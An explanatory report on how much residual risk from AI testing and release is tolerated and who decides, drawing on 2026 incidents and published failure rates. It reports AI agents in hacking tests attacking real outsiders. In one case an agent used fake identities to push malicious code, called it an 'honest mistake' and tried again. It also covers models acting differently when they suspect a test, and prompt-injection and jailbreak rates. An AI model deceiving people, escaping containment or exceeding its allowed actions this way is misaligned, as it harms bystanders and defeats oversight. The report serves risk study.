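# Acceptable residual risk to the public from testing and releasing AI, and who decides

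## What residual risk is, and how AI is tested and released

Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after people have taken all their precautions. Cars, for example, still kill people despite brakes, airbags and driver licensing. Companies such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google train artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and code instead of following hand-written rules. When these companies test or release a new model, some chance of harm remains, from a wrong answer about a drug dose to an intrusion into a stranger's computer. That risk falls partly on people who chose to use the model and partly on bystanders, who are people and organisations that face a risk without taking part in the activity that creates it.

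### Risk before and after precautions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £1,000 is an expected loss of £10. Multiplying makes unlike risks comparable, but it hides the difference between a likely small harm and an unlikely large one. One certain death a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death a year, yet many people who would accept the first would refuse the second.

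Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before any precautions, from residual risk, which is what remains after them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most mature safety-critical industries measure both to check whether a system meets a limit fixed in advance. For AI, the precautions are called safeguards, and they include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of what the model does, and isolation from the internet.

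As an example with invented numbers, suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with a chatbot, and without safeguards one in ten thousand would end in a particular harm, such as advice that makes a medical emergency worse. The inherent risk is then 100,000 cases a day. If the developer adds a filter that stops 99% of these cases, the residual risk is one case in a million conversations, which is still 1,000 cases a day, or 365,000 a year.

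The tiny rate and the large total describe the same harm. The developer can announce that 99.9999% of conversations pass without it, a newspaper can report a thousand victims a day, and both are telling the truth. Someone who has ten conversations a day has about a one in 270 chance of meeting the harm within a year. Readers of the first figure will probably think the chatbot safe, and readers of the second may want it withdrawn, so whoever picks the figure partly decides whether the risk seems acceptable. A limit on harm per conversation also doesn't cap the number of people harmed, because if use of the chatbot doubles, the total doubles while the rate stays the same.

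Rare harms are also hard to find in advance. A developer who ran 100,000 trial conversations with this chatbot would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cases. By the usual statistical rule, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations would therefore be compatible with up to 30,000 cases a day.

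Many AI developers now also use marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The result depends on the baseline. If users would otherwise switch to a rival chatbot that causes the same harm at the same rate, the marginal risk of the chatbot in the example is zero compared with that rival, even though a thousand people a day still come to harm. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little risk to the one before while the total rises unnoticed.

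### Why "acceptable" is a judgement of value

Even if everyone agrees on the thousand cases a day, somebody still has to decide whether the chatbot should stay on the market. That means weighing the harm against the good the chatbot does, and asking whether the people who suffer are the people who benefit and what it would take to reduce the thousand cases to a hundred. Two people with the same data can reach different decisions without either having made a mistake.

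The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to managing AI risk. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) does not set an acceptable level of risk, because that level depends heavily on the context and the use, and shifts as policies and norms change. NIST advises organisations that have no established guideline to follow to define a reasonable tolerance for themselves.

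Engineers often prefer the word "tolerable" to "acceptable". A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where reasonable. It lies between risks that nothing can justify and risks so low that they need no further work. The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") makes this division explicit. The condition of continued review and reduction matters because a risk that was tolerable last year can stop being tolerable if its owner stops reviewing it.

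An acceptance decision is the judgement, by a named person or body, that a residual risk may be taken. NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That description fits a firm risking its own money better than it fits AI, where residual risk, as NIST also observes, directly affects users and communities. The people harmed are often outside the organisation that accepted the risk.

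### From training to public release

A new model passes through several stages, and at each of them somebody accepts some risk, whether or not anyone writes the decision down.

Developers begin training a model by gathering and cleaning data. They then run pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise those they don't, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. An unfinished model that nobody uses endangers few outsiders, though a thief might copy it, and choices made during training shape what the model will later be able to do. The developer decides whether to continue, but sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during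 training, a commitment that Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) quote in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are as harmless as a written exam. Tests for dangerous abilities often run with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses to write an attack on a computer network may still be able to write one, and a user who gets around the filter or a thief who removes it could then use that ability. Developers therefore test without safeguards to learn about inherent risk, and with them to learn about residual risk. Anthropic, for instance, ran a virology trial with a version of its model Claude Mythos Preview that had no safeguards, and compared the people it helped with people who had an older model or no AI.

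Whether to give a model internet access during a test is a separate choice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for hacking ability, and its *Incident Report* gives two reasons for allowing access: a capable human attacker would have the internet, so a model without it would look weaker than it is, and the model needs to download tools for its task. But access also means the test can affect anyone with a computer on the internet. At this stage, whoever runs the test decides whether to accept that risk, which may be the developer, a contractor or a public body. AISI had judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In July 2026, during one of its tests, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using software tools) took unsanctioned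 action against real people and organisations.

Developers also bring in outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three arrangements: independent evaluations, reviews of its testing methods, and probing by subject experts. OpenAI says these have shaped its decisions about deployment, which still leaves the decisions to OpenAI. Working conditions can be poor. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described testers who sometimes got days instead of weeks and often shared a single connection with capped use. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

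Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no problems in a search does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly detect when some tasks are tests and behave differently in them. Evaluation therefore reduces uncertainty about residual risk, sometimes greatly, but whoever decides whether to accept that risk must still rely on an estimate.

Deployment, which means making a model available for real use, usually starts inside the company. Staff use the new model for programming and research while the public still has the old one. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Internal use can be risky even though no customer is involved, because the model may have access to the company's code, its security controls and the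 systems that train its successors, and some staff may work with versions that lack the usual filters. Delaney and colleagues list three ways this could go badly: sabotage of the company's own research, misuse by an insider, and the escape or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run a copy). Sabotage would directly affect the company, while the other two could harm anyone.

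The company also makes the decision, largely unobserved. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that visible problems in publicly released models bring criticism, and companies often respond by fixing them, but internal models attract no such attention. Ziosi and colleagues add that little is known about how companies decide on internal use, and that some researchers suspect formal procedures may be largely absent. Laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they plan to manage the risks of internal use and to follow that plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for it.

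Some models then go to a few chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general commercial release. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, so wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Limited release is a safeguard because fewer people have the tool, but a partner's careless employee or a leaked list of flaws would still endanger everyone who runs the affected software. Here too, the developer accepted the remaining risk and chose who would benefit first.

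Public release exposes the most people to risk. Users face bad advice and faulty work. Bystanders can be harmed by what users do with the model, such as making a fake sexual image of a classmate. Society faces diffuse harms, such as a loss of trust in photographs and recordings, for which no single victim could sue. Some forms of release are easier to reverse than others. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can add filters later or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies, so it has to accept at the time of release whatever risk later users and tools will bring.

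The developer usually makes this decision as well. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through policy and habit, and that there was no established way to check a developer's acceptance of risk before release. Most large developers do have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute judged that these frameworks had become more complete but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

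### Three questions about any leftover risk

A risk threshold would limit the harm that developers and governments tolerate, for example to a maximum number of cases of a given severity per year. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become due, because ability is easier to test than harm. But as Ziosi and colleagues argue, ability mainly shows that a harm is possible. It leaves out much of what determines how often the harm will happen, such as who is trying to cause it, so nobody can derive a figure like the thousand cases a day from a capability threshold.

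In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, a public regulator, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and companies have to meet it. In AI, the organization that creates a risk has mostly been the one to accept it. This is true of government institutes running tests as well as companies launching products. One reason for this arrangement is that the developer knows its model best. The objection is that the developer also gains the most from deciding that the risk is acceptable.

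When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports the tests they ran and the risks they know of. There is no standard procedure for public reporting on models in internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). NIST recommends that providers document residual risk partly so that users learn what might go wrong. Users who read this documentation can decide not to use the system, but reading it does not protect bystanders, because their exposure does not depend on their own choices.

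## Incident reports: harm to outsiders during AI tests

In 2026, AI models under test attacked people and companies that had no part in the tests. The UK's AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all acknowledged cases. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the organisations involved, which hold the records and have reputations to protect. Several have still been frank about what they had assumed, and their reports are rare accounts of decisions to accept risk going wrong.

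### The UK institute's test

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

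In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. A member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, tried to add the code again, and continued until it reached the run's text limit. The maintainer never approved the change.

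Mythos 5 also uploaded malware to a file-sharing service and tried to log in to a real developer's account. GPT-5.6 Sol took two milder actions. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model used real outside accounts and services, and put attack code on a publicly reachable server. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and AISI (2026) repeated this in October. But the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists software developers, open-source maintainers and users of GitHub, the website where the project's code is kept, as allegedly harmed. Both can be right if AISI counts only damage, such as a compromised computer, and the database also counts people who had to deal with the attack. A maintainer spent time on a dishonest proposal from fictitious people, and GitHub had to help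 clean up what the agents left behind.

The small amount of harm done is a poor measure of the risk. AISI acknowledged that some of the attempts nearly succeeded, and that alert people, not technical barriers, stopped them. If the maintainer had been more trusting, the malicious code could have reached everyone who installed the project's next version.

### A judgement that AISI did not revisit in time

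AISI admitted that it was slow to revisit a trade-off once "judged to be acceptable". Testers seldom state so plainly that they had accepted a risk to outsiders, but AISI's wording leaves out who made the judgement, when, and by what standard.

The judgement also concerned different models. The danger to strangers from open internet access is small when an agent gives up after a few failed attempts, but much larger when it can work for days, write persuasive emails and run several false identities at once. AISI's permission stayed the same as that risk grew. AISI has since said it will treat internet access as something people must actively justify "rather than a default". This suggests that until July a team could run such a test with open access without anyone deciding again that the risk was worth taking.

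AISI had not accepted the risk of the particular harm that nearly happened, either. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use the connection against real people, so it weighed the benefit of realism against an incomplete list of dangers. AISI said in its defence that this kind of goal-directed deception had until recently been largely theoretical, and that it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developer intends) needed an instruction to leave strangers alone.

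Two other facts weaken that defence. AISI was already using finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations, and could have reduced the risk by using them here. Some of the tasks were also faulty because their instructions prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. AISI says the faults don't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Still, the tester's mistakes in writing the tasks increased the risk to people outside the test.

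A public institute arguably has a better claim than a company to accept risk on the public's behalf, because it makes no profit from the model and answers to an elected government. But AISI answers to the British government, and its agents could reach anyone with a GitHub account, in any country.

### Two readings of the same evidence

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis. Their researchers had shared transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) and discussed their findings. They agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they disagreed about why.

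Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident for AISI with simulated responses and no internet connection. Before letting the model continue, they added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

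They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. In a reassessment of its own incidents in September, Anthropic had already found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues point to another possible cause. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

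Both explanations could be partly true, and the experiments don't separate them. The model's good behaviour helps protect strangers it might reach if training has made it more careful, but not if it was careful only because it noticed the test. Until someone can tell the two apart, testers would be unwise to count the improvement as a precaution when deciding whether to give a newer model internet access during a test.

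### Anthropic and its evaluator Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models in July, Anthropic searched its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all in test environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities.

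The first incident accounted for four of the six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had no part in the exercise but happened to share a name with its fictional target. The model took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

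In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers around the world use. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get into the company's database.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic first treated the model's stopping as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic later re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the company may have escaped further damage only by luck.

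Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after failing to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had knowingly accepted a risk to these organisations, because both companies believed that the test environments had no internet connection. Anthropic had accepted the risk of running models without the usual safeguards inside a sealed environment, a practice that it wrote in July "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew that its agents could reach outsiders, but it underestimated what they would do.

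Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now saw two faults in the models: a bias towards reading evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and a willingness to keep pursuing a task when doing so could cause harm.

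The revision changes the estimate of the remaining risk. If a wrong setting caused the incidents, correcting it removes most of the danger, but a fault in the model can surface again wherever somebody else makes a mistake. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

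In the six weeks between the two reports, the number of incidents rose, the known damage from one of them grew, and the explanation became less reassuring. First reports of this kind are therefore best treated as provisional.

OpenAI's models were involved in a similar accident at Irregular. In a test that should have had no internet access, a model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI said in August that Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data and was continuing its audit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the victim, so readers can't tell whether both accidents affected the same organisation.

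### OpenAI, Hugging Face and other developers

The break-in that prompted Anthropic's search was larger. In July, OpenAI's agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that a highly capable internal research model was the main driver, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, halted its hacking evaluations, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

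OpenAI had decided to run these models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The isolation itself failed in this case; no one had left a connection open by mistake. Tests of hacking ability measure how well a model can break into computer systems, and that same ability determines whether the test environment will contain it. The tester therefore has to accept a risk before the test can show how large it is. A cautious tester would assume that the model is better at hacking than expected and build the isolation accordingly.

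OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes the company as now requiring "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". This means OpenAI still makes the safety judgement, but makes part of it earlier. California has since sued the company over the attack.

Meta and Google have confirmed cases too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

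### How often it happened

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. AISI's 10 affected runs in 122 is about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5.

| Test runs | Affected runs | All runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
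| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 | none seen |

The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, it is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 7%.

Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted every kind of unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. AISI's total might well be zero by Anthropic's standard, so the difference in counts doesn't mean that AISI's testing was 2,000 times as dangerous.

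The totals also count different types of runs. All of AISI's runs had an open internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained one, and its July report gave no figure for how many actually had one. If the number were, hypothetically, 1,000, the rate would be one in 170. The mix of models and tasks also affects the comparison. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, and some of AISI's exercises had no permitted solution.

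The runs were not independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same exercise and the same victim, and some of AISI's agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. A different choice of exercises could have produced a very different count.

Anthropic's figure is also a minimum. The AI agents it used to search its records missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was later found in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This makes it less likely that those records contain another serious break-in, but the count does not include milder incidents.

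The wider search also shows how much a rate depends on which runs are counted. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, but the first stage found signs of internet access in fewer than 2% of those transcripts, and most of the rest probably had no way to harm an outsider. A rate per run also doesn't measure the number of victims, since a single run put malicious code on 15 systems.

Case reports can't show how often such harm happens where nobody has looked for it. Anthropic tried to contact the three companies in its first report but reached only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Nobody discovered the January break-in until August. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had reported a break-in of its own. A developer that has never searched its records has nothing to report, so outsiders can't tell it apart from a developer whose tests harmed no one. The number of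 known incidents will probably rise as more organisations search, even if the tests become safer.

### New containment rules for evaluators

After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations. It has since asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the tester should check the isolation before each evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run continuously so that a person can be alerted and the run ended if the model breaks those limits. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop such behaviour.

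AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them, and could now resume most of its work. AISI also said it was improving how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations, which addresses the failure it had admitted in August.

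In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide mainly for the senior leaders who authorise AI tests. It recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The AISI experiments support that warning. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack reduced its attacks from every sample to 12% of samples, a large improvement that still leaves a need for isolation.

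These measures should make a repeat less likely, but they do little to change who accepts the remaining risk. Anthropic's practices set no limit on that risk and give no role to anyone outside the two parties to a test. AISI is also drawing up best practice for developers, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on them.

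### Whether the knowledge justified the cost

AISI's main defence is that it exists to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It is better to discover a model's readiness to deceive strangers in 122 supervised runs than in millions of unsupervised ones. The incidents also led Anthropic to add tests for the behaviours its earlier checks had missed.

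However, AISI had designed the exercise to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would attack real people. It learned of the attack when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The discovery was valuable, but as a by-product of the test, it can't have been part of the reason for accepting the risk beforehand.

The bystanders bore the harm, and in the worst of these cases two of them also provided the protection that the test lacked, when a maintainer refused the code and a stranger examined it. AISI had not asked for their help, and they could not have known they were taking part in a government experiment.

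Much of what was learned later came from simulations that put nobody at risk, which suggests that testers could have learned a good deal without the open internet. But researchers knew what to simulate because of the real incident, and simulations become less informative as models learn to recognise them. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it would act on the real internet. Giving up realism makes tests less reliable, which may harm the public later, when a model that passed an unrealistic test goes on sale.

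The defence is therefore strong for testing dangerous abilities with the filters off, but weak for doing so with an open connection and no monitoring designed for the test. AISI improved its controls and resumed most of its testing in about nine weeks. Under the ALARP principle, a tester may leave a risk in place only if the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A nine-week delay does not seem grossly disproportionate to the benefit of protecting strangers from attack. AISI can fairly reply that this is easier to see in hindsight, since it had never before observed an agent targeting real people, but organisations that have read the 2026 reports can no longer make that argument.

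## Measurements of harm from AI systems in public use

Operators of released AI products can see what happens to millions of people, whereas a tester sees a few hundred runs of a model. Operators of chatbots, AI agents and driverless taxis publish some of what they see. Because they generally keep the product on the market afterwards, their figures give a rough idea of how much residual harm they tolerate.

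### Chatbot users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number at more than 900 million in February but gave no new shares. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media and technology for children, reported in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI was claiming over a billion by September 2026.

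| Possible sign in a week's chats | Share of users | Of 800 million (October 2025) | Of 1 billion (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same, though OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign. The counts are weekly, and different people go through a crisis in different weeks, so the number affected over a year must be larger, but how much larger can't be calculated from the weekly figures.

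Such rare events are hard to count, even for a company that holds all the conversations. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are at risk, and that a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases.

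The measured rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. That is a third of the share of users, even though the message measure used a broader definition that included implicit signs. A single worrying conversation puts a person in the weekly user count, while their messages on other subjects lower the percentage of messages that show such signs.

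These figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT. Whether it harms them depends partly on how it replies. OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader found that 91% of the replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. That share rose from 27% to 92% for other mental-health conversations, including psychosis and mania, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

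OpenAI picked the conversations behind the 9% error rate because they were likely to draw bad replies, and it cautioned that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Multiplying 9% by the 1.2 million people therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT failed 108,000 suicidal users a week. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* came close to this reading when it reported that the chatbot doesn't direct people to help 9% of the time.

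For normal traffic, OpenAI published only a relative improvement, an estimated 65% reduction in substandard replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.5 million people a week each received one reply in such a conversation, 52,500 replies a week would still be substandard at a rate of 3.5%, compared with 5,250 at 0.35%. OpenAI presumably estimated the rates before and after the update to calculate the reduction, but its announcement gave neither.

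Clinicians who judged whether replies were acceptable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a failure rate of 9% depends a good deal on whose judgement the grader follows.

OpenAI responded by retraining the model with help from more than 170 clinicians, sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and expanding access to crisis hotlines. It had introduced parental controls a month earlier. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI had therefore released earlier models without requiring these tests, and so had accepted a risk that it was not routinely measuring. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, while families brought lawsuits over several deaths.

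Outsiders have found larger gaps than OpenAI's scores suggest. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. After the launch, ChatGPT offered no such resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one.

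The testers also set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and used them to talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. On accounts with weeks of such conversations, the testers received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour.

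Adults posing as teenagers wrote Common Sense Media's prompts, and the organization didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed, so its results, like OpenAI's, can't be converted into a failure rate for real teenagers. But its reviewers tested the product as a family would encounter it, and a parent who relies on an alert needs it to arrive the first time. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it to them.

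### Failure rates in system cards

Developers also publish failure rates when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the most capable model OpenAI had released widely at the time. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2, but the card shows what OpenAI knew about the model's failures on the day of release.

Some failures happen when a user asks for something forbidden and gets it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to talk the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

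Other harms begin when a stranger hides instructions in a web page or email. An AI agent that reads them may obey them as if they came from its user. The person harmed, perhaps by losing money or private data, may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI measured this vulnerability with its own automated attacks, and Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
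|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden hacking help | The model doesn't refuse a request | 41% | 8.5% |
| Hidden instructions, OpenAI's test | An attack succeeds on a single query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Hidden instructions, Gray Swan's test | At least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Office tasks with built-in traps, default settings | The agent causes an unintended harm | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The two results for hidden instructions differ partly because the 0.21% rate is for single queries, while Gray Swan's 8.5% allows 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The remaining gap probably reflects different attacks and settings.

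The attacker's number of attempts matters more on the open web. If agents read a page containing malicious instructions a million times and obeyed them 0.21% of the time, the attack would succeed 2,100 times. Cheaper or smaller models in the same family may also do worse than the flagship. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's figure for a sister model, which implies a 2.87% success rate for attackers, or about 28,700 successes per million readings. Estimating the number of victims would require knowing how often agents encounter such pages, which the test scores don't include.

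In the office tasks, agents worked with email, sales and project-management software, with unclear instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes more likely. Under default settings, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests for such transactions and leaked data in 4.5% of the tests for leaks. OpenAI's instructions to the agent on when to stop and ask the user for approval cut the overall failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

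OpenAI either designed all these tests to be difficult or used difficult ones, so they overstate the failure rate in everyday use. The tests of harmful requests also leave out the real product's filters and monitoring, so they come closer to measuring inherent risk than residual risk. But a hard test may be a fair guide to what determined attackers will achieve.

OpenAI released Astra with extra monitoring of agents that use software tools. It said it tests the model's responses to harmful requests to make sure they meet its "safety bar", but its explanation didn't define the bar numerically. These tests mainly compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A large improvement on the previous model is good news, but it doesn't show whether 3% is low enough.

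Readers also depend on the developer to measure correctly. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a test of health advice, because it had set up the test wrongly.

### Driverless taxis and the human baseline

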